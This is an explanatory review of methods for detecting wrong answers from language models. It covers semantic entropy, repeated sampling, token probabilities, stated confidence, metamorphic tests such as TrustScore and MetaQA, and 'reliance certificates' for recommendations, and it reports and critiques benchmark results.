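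A general-purpose language model can also judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this in most of their experiments because its decisions agreed well with those of human raters. The drawback is the number of calls. The yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT needs one call for every pairing of a sentence with a sample, or about 160 calls for a typical passage of eight sentences. The model also has to be capable enough. Manakul and colleagues found that LLaMA and a smaller version of GPT-3 could not do the comparison.

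*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) introduces uqlm, a Python toolkit that lets developers try several of these methods. It puts exact matching, entailment and embedding scores on a common scale from 0 to 1. To put semantic entropy on the same scale, it divides the entropy by its highest possible value and subtracts the result from 1, so the tenant's question would score 0.65. Bouchard and Chauhan tested the toolkit with two older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, taking 15 extra samples per question. Scores based on entailment usually did best, but the rankings changed from one benchmark to the next. For example, embedding similarity did very well on one multiple-choice set and poorly on PopQA, a set of open-ended factual questions.

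Different tools calculate "semantic entropy" differently, so the same ten replies can get different scores, which makes results hard to compare. The version in uqlm counts all answers equally. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, weights answers by their probability, or equally if the probabilities are missing.

### Whether people see the same agreement

Telling the tenant that seven of ten answers agreed is useful only if she would have grouped the answers the same way. Researchers had mostly judged consistency measures by how well they predict errors. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead compared the measures with people's judgements of how similar the answers were.

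They took 50 questions about short stories from the CoQA research dataset and 50 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They divided these 100 prompts among three small open models and collected ten responses to each prompt. 2,976 participants each rated five pairs of responses for similarity in meaning on a six-point scale, which gave 14,880 ratings. A response's consistency score was its average similarity to the other nine.

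Four common text-similarity measures had overall correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 with people's ratings of the pairs, where 1 would mean that the measure and the people ranked the pairs in the same order. For the consistency of a response with the rest of its set, the best existing measure, based on embeddings, had a correlation of about 0.8, and semantic entropy had a lower one. Wu and colleagues also used the ratings to train a formula that combines 16 statistics from the model's raw token scores. It did as well as the embedding measure and requires only one response.

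Software and people often agreed much less on the real prompts. For Llama's responses, the embedding measure's correlation with people's ratings was 0.91 on the story questions and 0.70 on the real prompts. This suggests that counting agreeing answers is least dependable for the kind of open-ended request that people actually make.

However, the ratings are an imperfect standard for error detection. Two nearly identical replies can't both be right if one gives 24 hours and the other 48. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the measures closest to people's ratings also catch the most errors.

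### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer can mix right and wrong statements, so a single score for the whole text is not much help. Regenerating the text and comparing the versions sentence by sentence does not work well either, because the versions may cover different things. For example, one version of a biography may cover the subject's family where another covers her career, and this difference does not show whether either is true.

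Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by turning each claim into questions. A language model splits the text into single claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that it could answer. The original model then answers every question three times. The software calculates the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question are refusals such as "unknown", the software gives that question the highest possible entropy.

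They tried this on biographies of 21 little-known people written by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The method picked out false claims better than two procedures in which GPT-4 judged the claims itself. However, it needs eighteen new answers per claim, or nearly 130 for a one-paragraph biography with about seven claims. The main source of mistakes was the questions, some of which missed the point of the claim.

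Comparing each claim with whole regenerated passages takes less computation, since the same set of samples can be used for every claim. SelfCheckGPT does this for whole sentences rather than individual claims, although a sentence can mix true and false facts. In its yes-or-no version, a regenerated passage that leaves out a true fact also counts against the sentence containing that fact, because the passage does not support it.

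*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version for claims that avoids this problem but has another. An entailment model marks each of 25 samples as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral, and the score is the entropy over those three groups. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 samples support the claim or all 25 contradict it, because either way they form one group. A developer who uses this score would need a separate rule for claims that most samples contradict.

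### Comparison with token probabilities and stated confidence

Ten extra answers cost about ten times as much as one. Two cheaper signals are available from a single answer: the token probabilities, if the provider reveals them, and the confidence rating that the model outputs when prompted for one.

Gabriel and Wang measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were at only the first meaningful token of the answer. This measure had an average AUROC of 0.820, slightly above the 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten samples, and it needed about an eleventh of the computation. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.700. Adding the agreement score to the first-token score raised its AUROC by only 0.02 on average, so most of the useful information in the repeated answers was already available at the first token.

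Other studies favour repeated answers, at least for some questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares semantic entropy with the probability of the whole answer. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy scored 0.884 on trivia and answer probability scored 0.664, but both scored about 0.69 on medical questions. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), a larger Llama model answered questions about tables. Its stated confidence scored 0.522, barely better than chance, while agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.752.

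The most recent model in these comparisons is GPT-5.4, which is older than the GPT-6 models. Pawar and colleagues tested it on seven datasets, including one of finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience. On that dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.507, no better than guessing, while a score based on token probabilities had 0.721.

| Study | Models | Samples | Spread of repeated answers | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
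|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral | 10 | 0.79 | 0.69 | – |
| Gabriel and Wang | Three models, 7–8 billion parameters | 10 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* | Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 0.75 | – | 0.52 |
| Pawar and colleagues, seven datasets | GPT-5.4 | 10 or 20 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.56–0.81 | – |

Only part of the fall in the last row is real, so it doesn't show that repeated sampling has stopped working on strong models. Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong, and the entropy is then zero whatever the answer. But some of those groups formed because the embedding thresholds were loose. Without a threshold, the similarity measure did better with GPT-5.4 than with the older GPT-4.1 mini on two of the datasets, rising from 0.468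 to 0.750 on one of them. The datasets were also small, with 30 to 200 questions each, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a low figure for another fairly recent model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a frequency-based confidence score for a Gemini 2.5 model had an AUROC of 0.617.

Token probabilities don't reliably catch repeated errors either. Pawar and colleagues examined wrong answers whose samples all fell into one group. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these answers had lower token uncertainty than the typical right answer.

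### Reasoning models and the value of more samples

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so each extra sample takes a lot of computation. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. They compared agreement among the samples, the model's stated confidence, and a plain average of the two. The table gives the AUROC for each.

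| Questions | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Average of both, 2 samples | Average of both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Sciences | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence and agreement over two samples worked better than using either signal alone over eight. Stated confidence, averaged over the same number of samples, also did better than agreement in all three areas, except in law, where agreement scored 0.668 and stated confidence 0.594 with eight samples.

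Stated confidence did much better here than it did on tables. One likely reason is that a reasoning model has often weighed several answers before it states its confidence. Del and colleagues also ran one of the models with both short and long reasoning, and agreement was a much weaker signal with long reasoning. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

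The AUROC for two samples has a simple interpretation, because two samples can only agree or disagree. For any check with just two outcomes,

AUROC = 0.5 + (recall − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2

The AUROC of 0.666 for the sciences therefore means that disagreement was 33 percentage points more common on wrong answers than on right ones. By the same formula, the imaginary test suite that flagged 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones has an AUROC of 0.75, about the same as eight samples give on the sciences.

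Extra samples give finer scores, but each adds less than the one before. For agreement on the sciences, going from two samples to five raised the AUROC by 0.066, and going from five to eight raised it by only 0.023. Manakul and colleagues also found that the correlation between their scores for whole passages and people's ratings was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with twenty.

Small samples also miss rare answers, so they tend to understate the entropy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tests corrections for this by comparing estimates from 10 samples with a reference value from 100. One correction uses Good and Turing's statistical rule that the chance of the next sample bringing a new meaning is about equal to the share of samples whose meaning has appeared only once. For the tenant's question, that share is one in ten. Such corrections made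 little difference to error detection with GPT-5.4 in Pawar and colleagues' tests, where one based on this rule changed the AUROC by about 0.01 or less on six of the seven datasets and lowered it by more on the seventh. Other work aims to reduce the computation needed, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to do so.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output. No method came first in all settings, though methods that combine several signals did well in most of them. Bouchard and Chauhan's weighted average of scores likewise came first or second on four of their six benchmarks, but a developer needs answers already marked right or wrong to choose the weights.

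### From benchmark questions to users' questions

All these experiments use an answer key to measure how reliably a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. When a score ranks well, keeping only the high-scoring answers can greatly improve accuracy. On NQ-Open, a set of Google queries, Gemini 1.0 Pro was right 28% of the time. Among the answers that scored at least 0.6 on Bouchard and Chauhan's best consistency measure, 63% were right, though that still left more than a third wrong.

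The right cut-off for flagging answers in a ranking depends on the questions, and Gabriel and Wang warn that developers must set it separately for each field. Setting it requires answers from that field that have been marked right or wrong. A developer can collect these for a narrow product, such as a chatbot for tenants, but can hardly do so for an assistant that answers questions on everything.

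Benchmark questions also differ from everyday ones because researchers need plenty of errors to study and choose conditions that produce them. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with some of their questions because the models were right too often when they had them. Gabriel and Wang's models answered only 24% of the PopQA questions correctly. When models make this many errors, a far larger share of flagged answers will be wrong than with a chatbot that is nearly always right.

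GPT-4 marked most of the answers for Farquhar and colleagues, and a Qwen model did the same for Gabriel and Wang, so some of the errors in these figures may come from the marking.

NQ-Open comes closest to real use, since its questions began as searches by ordinary people. But it includes only questions that have a known answer and make sense without any other text. It would exclude a question from a tenant who describes her lease and asks what her landlord may do next.

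## Benchmark experiments that change the question or the answer

Rewording a question sometimes exposes an error that repeating the question would miss because the model makes it every time. Software can reword the question, reverse it or make a new question from the answer, then check whether the replies satisfy a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how correct replies should relate to each other.

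Developers have many relations to choose from. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. Most require the output to stay the same after the change, and the next largest group requires it to differ. Generated tests can be faulty, usually because the change altered the meaning too much or too little.

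### Ways of altering a question

A paraphrased question should get the same answer as the original. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, tested this on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o gave the same answer to 86% of the rephrased questions and Gemini to 82%. When the questions came with a background passage, the figures rose to 96% and 92%. A paraphrase is faulty if it changes the meaning. For example, GPT-4o answered yes when asked whether Orange County, California, requires airplanes to be quiet, but no when "silent" replaced "quiet". Both answers could be right, since no airplane is silent.

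A model should give the same answer to a multiple-choice question whatever the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of them. The model also settled on the fourth option about 15% of the time, against an expected 25%, regardless of its content. A shuffle is faulty if an option refers to others by position, because an option such as "Both A and B" changes meaning once A and B have moved.

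A negated yes-or-no question should get the opposite answer. Negation produced some of the lowest pass rates in Racharak and colleagues' tests, at 66% for GPT-4o and 60% for Gemini without a background passage. Badly worded questions may have caused some of the failures. One test changed "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon", which means almost the same thing, so a model that correctly gave the same answer twice would fail.

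Swapping subject and object either preserves the relation or changes it, depending on the verb. If Anna is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Anna, but if Anna is Ben's mother, Ben is her son. Cho and colleagues tested both kinds of relation on a task in which the model names the relation between two people or things. The models failed 6% of the tests with two-way relations, such as marriage, and 80% of those with one-way relations. The test is faulty if the software mistakes a one-way relation for a two-way one, for example by assuming that Ben admires Anna because Anna admires Ben.

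Software can also ask a follow-up question whose answer is implied by the original answer. The tenant's chatbot failed this check when it gave 48 hours as the minimum notice but said that a landlord who gave 30 hours' notice had not broken the law. The check is faulty if the implication has exceptions. For example, 30 hours' notice can be legal if the law lets landlords enter at short notice for emergency repairs.

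Another check tests whether the model chooses its own answer again when it is listed with several distractors, which are plausible alternatives. This check is unreliable when a distractor is also correct. For example, if the question asks for a city that gets more rain than Seattle, and the model first answers Miami and then picks New Orleans from the list, both answers are correct.

If a chatbot searches for documents before it answers, testing software can change those documents. Adding an irrelevant page or reordering the pages should leave the answer unchanged, while changing a figure the answer depends on should change it. The test is faulty if the added page is relevant. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to such systems.

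### One answer through a small suite

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the longest river in Europe, and it answers "the Danube". The right answer is the Volga, which is roughly 3,500 km long, while the Danube is about 2,850 km. The table shows eight checks with invented replies.

| Check | What the software asks | Reply that fits "the Danube" | Model's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same question, five times | The Danube | The Danube, five times | Pass |
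| Paraphrase | Which is the EU's longest river? | The Danube | The Danube | Pass |
| Option order | Danube, Rhine, Volga or Dnieper? Then the same list reversed | The Danube both times | The Danube, then the Volga | Fail |
| Negation | Is it true that the Danube is not Europe's longest river? | No | Yes | Fail |
| Reversal | On which continent is the Danube the longest river? | Europe | Europe | Pass |
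| Implied follow-up | Is the Volga shorter than the Danube? | Yes | No | Fail |
| Distractors | Danube, Rhine, Elbe, Loire or none of these? | The Danube | The Danube | Pass |
| Retrieved documents | The same question, with a page about lakes added | The Danube | The Danube | Pass |

Three checks fail, so the system flags the answer. If it had used only repetition and the paraphrase, it would have shown a wrong answer with no failed checks.

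Two of the passed checks are weak evidence that the answer is correct. The paraphrase changed "Europe" to "the EU", whose longest river is the Danube. If the chatbot had correctly answered "the Volga", the same faulty paraphrase would have caused a false alarm. The distractor check left out the Volga, so the model could avoid the Danube only by choosing "none of these". A count of "three of eight checks failed" would hide these differences. The failed follow-up is more useful to the reader because it names the river to look up.

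### TrustScore: choosing the same answer from a list

*TrustScore* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on the distractor check. The model first answers an open question. The software then asks the question again with five options: the model's own answer, three distractors and "None of the above". It repeats this with new distractors up to a set number of times. The test stops with a score of 0 the first time the model picks another option, and the score is 1 if the model picks its own answer every time.

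To make a distractor, the software replaces words in the answer. It starts with words that do not appear in the question, taking names first, then nouns and numbers, then verbs and adjectives. It first looks for replacements among entries of the same type in DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, so the Danube would probably become another river. If that fails, it looks for words with a similar meaning, and if that fails too, it uses random words of the same part of speech.

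The test used 1,000 questions from five datasets and three models that are now very old. People marked all 3,000 answers as correct or incorrect. The table gives the correlation between each score and their marks, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | TrustScore's choice test | Check against retrieved evidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 0.313 | 0.593 | 0.613 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.539 |
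| GPT-3.5 | 0.353 | 0.449 | 0.484 |

The choice test was therefore somewhat informative, but less so than a fact-check, and it added only a little when evidence was available. Its all-or-nothing scoring is also likely to cause false alarms. A model that picks its own right answer 97% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in ten tries. Scoring the share of tries passed would penalize a single failure less.

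### MetaQA: rewording and negating the answer

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaQA, a four-step method that changes the answer instead of the question. It uses only the model that gave the answer.

1. The model answers the question in a short, complete sentence.
2. The model writes several variations of that sentence. Some are synonym mutations, which reword it, and the others are antonym mutations, which negate it.
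3. In a separate query for each variation, the model replies "Yes", "No" or "Not sure" to whether it is true.
4. The software gives each reply a number of points and averages them.

If the original answer is right, the model should accept the rewordings and reject the negations. Points count against the answer:

| Model's reply | Points for a rewording | Points for a negation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
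| No | 1 | 0 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose MetaQA tests the answer "The longest river in Europe is the Danube" with five rewordings and five negations. The model accepts two rewordings and rejects three, which adds 3 points, one for each rejection. It accepts three negations, rejects one and is unsure about one, which adds 3.5 points, one for each acceptance and half for the unsure response. The score is 6.5 ÷ 10 = 0.65. MetaQA flags any answer that scores at least 0.5, so it flags this one.

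One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows how this can catch an error that repetition misses. When asked an open question, a model answered that humans typically use about 10% of their brains, a well-known myth. Its repeated answers were so alike that SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with fresh samples, gave a score of only 0.2. When MetaQA asked the model to judge reworded versions of the claim, the model marked them as false, and MetaQA's score was 0.75.

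The same example contains a faulty test. One supposed negation, that 90% of the brain is typically unused, restates the myth. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes write such double negations, which can cause both false alarms and missed errors.

They tested MetaQA on 1,582 questions from three datasets:

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and Yang and colleagues updated the accepted answers to 238 of them.
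- HotpotQA has questions that require combining or comparing several facts, and they drew 610 at random.
- FreshQA has questions that need up-to-date knowledge or contain a false premise, and they used 155 dated before 2023.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three datasets, with wrong answers as the positive class.

| Model | MetaQA | SelfCheckGPT |
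|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.584 | 0.403 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.589 | 0.449 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.427 | 0.229 |

MetaQA did better with every model, but the exact margins are less certain because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper's summary gives the Mistral-7B scores as 0.435 and 0.205, which differ slightly from the averages of its detailed results. For Llama on HotpotQA, the printed F1 is also much higher than the printed precision and recall imply. Correcting it would lower MetaQA's Llama average to about 0.53.

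A bigger doubt about the comparison concerns temperature. Yang and colleagues report using a temperature of 0.1 for all models in all experiments. MetaQA worked best at low temperatures, but SelfCheckGPT relies on differences between replies, and replies barely vary at 0.1. Yang and colleagues also mention that SelfCheckGPT had done best at 0.5 in preliminary trials, so it is unclear which setting produced its samples. If it was 0.1, the results understate how well repetition can work.

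All four models are also old. GPT-4o, the strongest, was wrong on 17% to 28% of the questions, depending on the dataset, and the others were wrong on about half of the HotpotQA questions. MetaQA's advantage could be larger or smaller with current models, which make different errors and may be better at writing and judging the variations.

### Other metamorphic methods for factual errors

The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes several alternatives to MetaQA. DrHall has the model answer a question in different ways, such as reasoning step by step or working in another language, and uses a vote among the answers to detect and correct errors. CID tests ChatGPT's answers to technical questions about software by asking reworded questions. Other methods check database queries that a model has written. If the checking software adds a condition to the user's request, the new results should be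 a subset of the old ones, and this can be checked without knowing the right query.

MetaRAG is a method for chatbots that retrieve documents. It splits an answer into single facts, rewords and negates each one, and checks the variations against the documents, so it can show which part of an answer lacks support. Checking against documents makes the method partly a fact-check, and it depends on the documents being right. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) proposes another method for the same kind of system.

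*Drowzee* (2024) also uses metamorphic relations, but it compares the model's replies with known answers. It takes facts from a knowledge base, applies logical rules to derive new ones, and turns those into questions. For example, if an elephant is bigger than a dog and a dog is bigger than a cat, then an elephant is bigger than a cat. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025) extends the method to facts about time. This is a good way to produce many new test questions before a model's release, and it can catch self-consistent errors. However, it cannot check the model's answer to a user's question that the knowledge base does not cover.

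### How many failed checks reveal real faults

Cho and colleagues tested 36 of their 191 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model. The four tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating the sentiment of a text, and identifying how two people or things are related. In about 560,000 tests, the models violated the relation being tested 18% of the time on average. The rate was close to zero for some relations and 80% for the one that swapped subject and object.

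To find out how many violations were real faults, they examined 967 by hand, drawing about three at random from each combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be real faults. The proportion was similar for all three models but varied by task and relation.

The most common cause of the other violations was a badly altered input. Some alterations changed the text too much, as when a relation that adds spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" Others changed it too little to produce the different output that the relation required. Replacing words with synonyms caused violations in sentiment rating, because a "superb" film may deserve a higher score than a "great" one.

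Other false violations came from the software that compared the outputs. In question answering, 31% arose because the software did not match "unknown" with a similarly worded reply that meant the same thing. In naming relations, 24% arose because several answers were correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gave each answer once was right both times. Neither problem arose when the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, because it had to choose one of three fixed labels.

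Cho and colleagues recommend starting with relations that models often violate and that rarely give false alarms. Their examples are inserting extra words, swapping the subject and object of a one-way relationship, and capitalising nouns and adjectives, which should strengthen the sentiment. Changing the capitalisation of a question also worked well across tasks.

Rerunning failed tests can remove some false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times, and 28% failed on all ten runs. Among the violations they had examined by hand, those caused by faulty comparison of outputs rarely recurred on every run. However, 46% of those caused by a badly altered input did, compared with 21% of the real faults. Keeping only the most persistent failures would therefore also keep many tests with badly altered inputs. Checking the alterations before use is a better way to deal with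 this problem. Zhang and colleagues had a second model inspect each altered question, and it approved 98.8% of them.

### A real fault may not be in the answer on the screen

In the 62% figure, a violation counts as a real fault if the model was wrong on either version of the input, so the figure is not the share of flags that would be correct for a user. If the model answered the original question correctly and got only the altered one wrong, the violation reveals a weakness to the tester but is a false alarm for the user.

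Cho and colleagues also compared the original answers with the datasets' answer keys, which lets us estimate how often this happens. In the question-answering task, 24% of the original answers were wrong according to the key. The wrong answers failed their checks about 13% of the time and the right ones about 12% of the time, so a failed check provided almost no information about whether the original answer was wrong. The two rates also differed by only a few percentage points in the other three tasks.

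This result probably understates what a well-designed suite can do. The figures pool all 36 relations, many of which insert typing errors or random characters and so mostly test how well the model handles damaged text. Each test also used only one alteration. Software marked the free-text answers by their similarity to the answer key, which is another source of error.

Zhang and colleagues found that low agreement across a finance question and three altered versions of it was about five times as common for wrong answers as for right ones. They used newer models and inspected the altered questions first, so the improvement may not come only from combining several versions.

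### Altered inputs compared with plain repetition

Zhang and colleagues' study also lets us compare types of alteration on fairly recent models. The table shows the percentage of all answers that were wrong but still scored at least 0.8 for consistency, so a lower figure means the check missed fewer errors. Their version of repetition kept the question the same but varied the instructions for reasoning about it.

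| Change between runs | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Paraphrase | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| Translation | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Options in a different order | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Wrong options reworded | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 9.7% | 7.8% |

Paraphrasing missed slightly more errors than repetition did, and translation slightly fewer. These small differences may mean little, since not every alteration suited every question. But the results give no sign that rewording a question exposes many errors that repetition would miss. Adding irrelevant text looks like a poor check, perhaps because a model can easily ignore it and give the same wrong answer. The breakdown covers only consistent errors, so it does not show which alterations cause the most false alarms.

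For GPT 5.5, 6.3% of answers were wrong and stayed largely the same after the question was negated, compared with 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. A check that flags answers that don't change under negation could therefore catch many of GPT 5.5's errors but almost none of Claude's. Whether it would be worth using on GPT 5.5 depends on how often it would also flag right answers that the model failed to change.

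MetaQA provides the clearest evidence that changing the answer can catch more errors than repeating the question. F1 does not include the number of correct answers a method leaves unflagged, but Yang and colleagues' precision, recall and error rates together give the false-alarm rates below.

| Model and questions | Method | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | MetaQA | 46% | 4% |
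| | SelfCheckGPT | 22% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | MetaQA | 58% | 7% |
| | SelfCheckGPT | 47% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, FreshQA | MetaQA | 47% | 6% |
| | SelfCheckGPT | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | MetaQA | 73% | 37% |
| | SelfCheckGPT | 59% | 13% |

With GPT-4o, MetaQA caught about twice as many errors on two of the datasets and raised only slightly more false alarms. With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA (the last pair of rows), MetaQA caught more errors but flagged nearly three times as many right answers. Its F1 was still higher, at 0.717 against 0.695, but more than half of GPT-3.5's answers there were wrong, and F1 gives little weight to false alarms when errors are so common.

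MetaQA probably does better with GPT-4o because it varies the answer rather than the question. If a method alters the question, the model may repeat its mistake or make a new one unrelated to the answer the user sees. With MetaQA, the model judges variations of that answer instead of producing a new one. This helps with errors like the brain myth, which the model can reject on inspection. It cannot help when the model accepts the false statement in every wording.

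With GPT-4o, MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT used similar numbers of tokens, about 15 and 18 times as many, respectively, as a single plain answer. Yang and colleagues found that more variations improved results with diminishing gains, and they chose ten as a reasonable compromise.

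## A full test suite for one answer: the reliance certificate

MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT each rely on one kind of check, and their designers could test them against answer keys. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as which of two suppliers to choose, have no answer key. For choices like this between two options, Vardi and Sedoc designed a test suite that software generates separately for each recommendation. The result, which they call a reliance certificate, puts the recommendation in one of four categories.

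The categories describe how widely a recommendation holds, a property that Vardi and Sedoc call epistemic warrant. Suppose someone asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and the model recommends a laptop. That advice might hold for every kind of college student, or fail for some. It might also hold for people who are not in college.

### Four tiers of tests

The model first answers the original question at temperature 0, which gives the reference recommendation. The software then runs four tiers of tests and counts how often the recommendation reverses. The table uses invented results for the laptop question.

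| Tier | What changes | Example | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The same question, at temperature 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | The wording, but not the decision | Which is worse for college students, a laptop or a tablet? | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | The context becomes narrower | Which is better for art students? | 1 of 8 |
| 3 | The context becomes wider or shifts to a related one | Which is better for high-school students? | 3 of 8 |

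Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, writes the tests for tiers 1 to 3, whichever model is under test. For tier 1, it swaps the options, turns "better" into "worse", does both at once, and replaces a word in the context with a close synonym. The software keeps a synonym only if it is close enough to the original word on a standard measure of word similarity. This left an average of 4.2 tier 1 tests per question. Haiku writes eight tests for each of tiers 2 and 3, and the software runs them all without screening.

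The rule for turning reversals into a category is strict:

- No Warrant: at least one reversal in tier 0 or tier 1.
- Conditional Warrant: no reversals in tiers 0 and 1, but at least one in tier 2.
- Basic Warrant: no reversals in tiers 0 to 2, but at least one in tier 3.
- Strong Warrant: no reversals at all.

The laptop recommendation therefore gets Conditional Warrant. The advice can still be right despite the reversal for art students, but the user first needs to know what kind of student the device is for. Without that reversal, the category would be Basic, and the three reversals in tier 3 would only be a reason not to apply the advice to other groups. If just one of the ten repeats had favoured the tablet, the category would be No Warrant, even if the model had passed every other test.

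This makes the lowest category very broad, since a recommendation with one stray reply falls into the same category as one the model chose at random. The certificate also keeps the counts for each tier, so a user who saw "1 of 10" could tell these cases apart.

### Validation without an answer key

Nobody can mark these recommendations right or wrong, so Vardi and Sedoc looked for indirect evidence that the categories mean what they should. They first checked the tests themselves by asking 18 people to compare 24 altered questions with the originals and judge whether each was narrower, broader, about equally broad, or related in some other way. The majority agreed with the intended tier for 23 of the 24. Individual ratings matched the intended tier 98% of the time for narrower contexts, 78% for rewordings and 72% for wider or related contexts.

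The next study compared the categories with expert judgement. It used 40 questions in ten sets of four, one for each category. Subject experts wrote five of the sets, and Vardi and Sedoc wrote the rest and had experts review them, all before any model saw the questions. For all six models tested, the average category rose or stayed level with each step up in expert grade, and a statistical test supported the upward trend for five. The category exactly matched the experts' for 60% of questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but for only 30% with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano. Random matching within each set would give 25%.

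One result comes close to a test of correctness. On the 30 questions where the experts expected some support, they also named the better option. Every model recommendation on these questions that was rated above No Warrant matched the experts' choice. Vardi and Sedoc don't report how often recommendations rated No Warrant matched it, so it is unclear how well the categories separated good advice from bad.

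The largest study used 100 questions on 22 everyday and professional topics taken from real chatbot conversations. Vardi and Sedoc asked 63 people to choose between the same options, which gave 20 to 22 choices per question. They measured human consensus as the difference between the two vote counts divided by the total, so 0 is an even split and 1 is unanimity. They expected more consensus on widely supported recommendations because people who picture different kinds of student would still give the same answer. The table shows how many of the 100 recommendations fell into the lowest and highest categories, and how the category correlated with human consensus and with the model's stated confidence.

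| Model | No Warrant | Strong Warrant | Correlation with human consensus | Correlation with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 32 | 0.585 | 0.541 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 26 | 0.557 | 0.641 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 27 | 0.520 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 31 | 0.497 | 0.591 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 36 | 0.411 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 9 | 0.369 | 0.227 |
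| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 15 | 0.145 | 0.219 |

The correlation with consensus was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. It hardly changed when Vardi and Sedoc controlled for how long people took to choose, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain it.

The correlations depend on how the tests are written. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote the tests from revised instructions, the correlation stayed significant but fell for all five models evaluated with both versions. It fell from 0.557 to 0.384 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.411 to 0.283 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

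The categories also contain information that stated confidence does not. Adding the category to stated confidence improved the prediction of human consensus for all seven models, significantly so in the statistical sense for five. When asked whether it is better for a music artist to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat venue, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence, yet both reversed their recommendation when the software repeated the question and when it reworded it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence in its recommendation on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but that recommendation passed every test.

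### What the certificate cannot establish

Human consensus is an imperfect measure of correctness. When 22 people were asked whether coal or solar power does more environmental damage for the same amount of energy, they split 14 to 8, although coal is far more polluting. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the experts' categories most closely but had only the fifth-highest correlation with consensus, so a better certificate does not necessarily agree more with the public.

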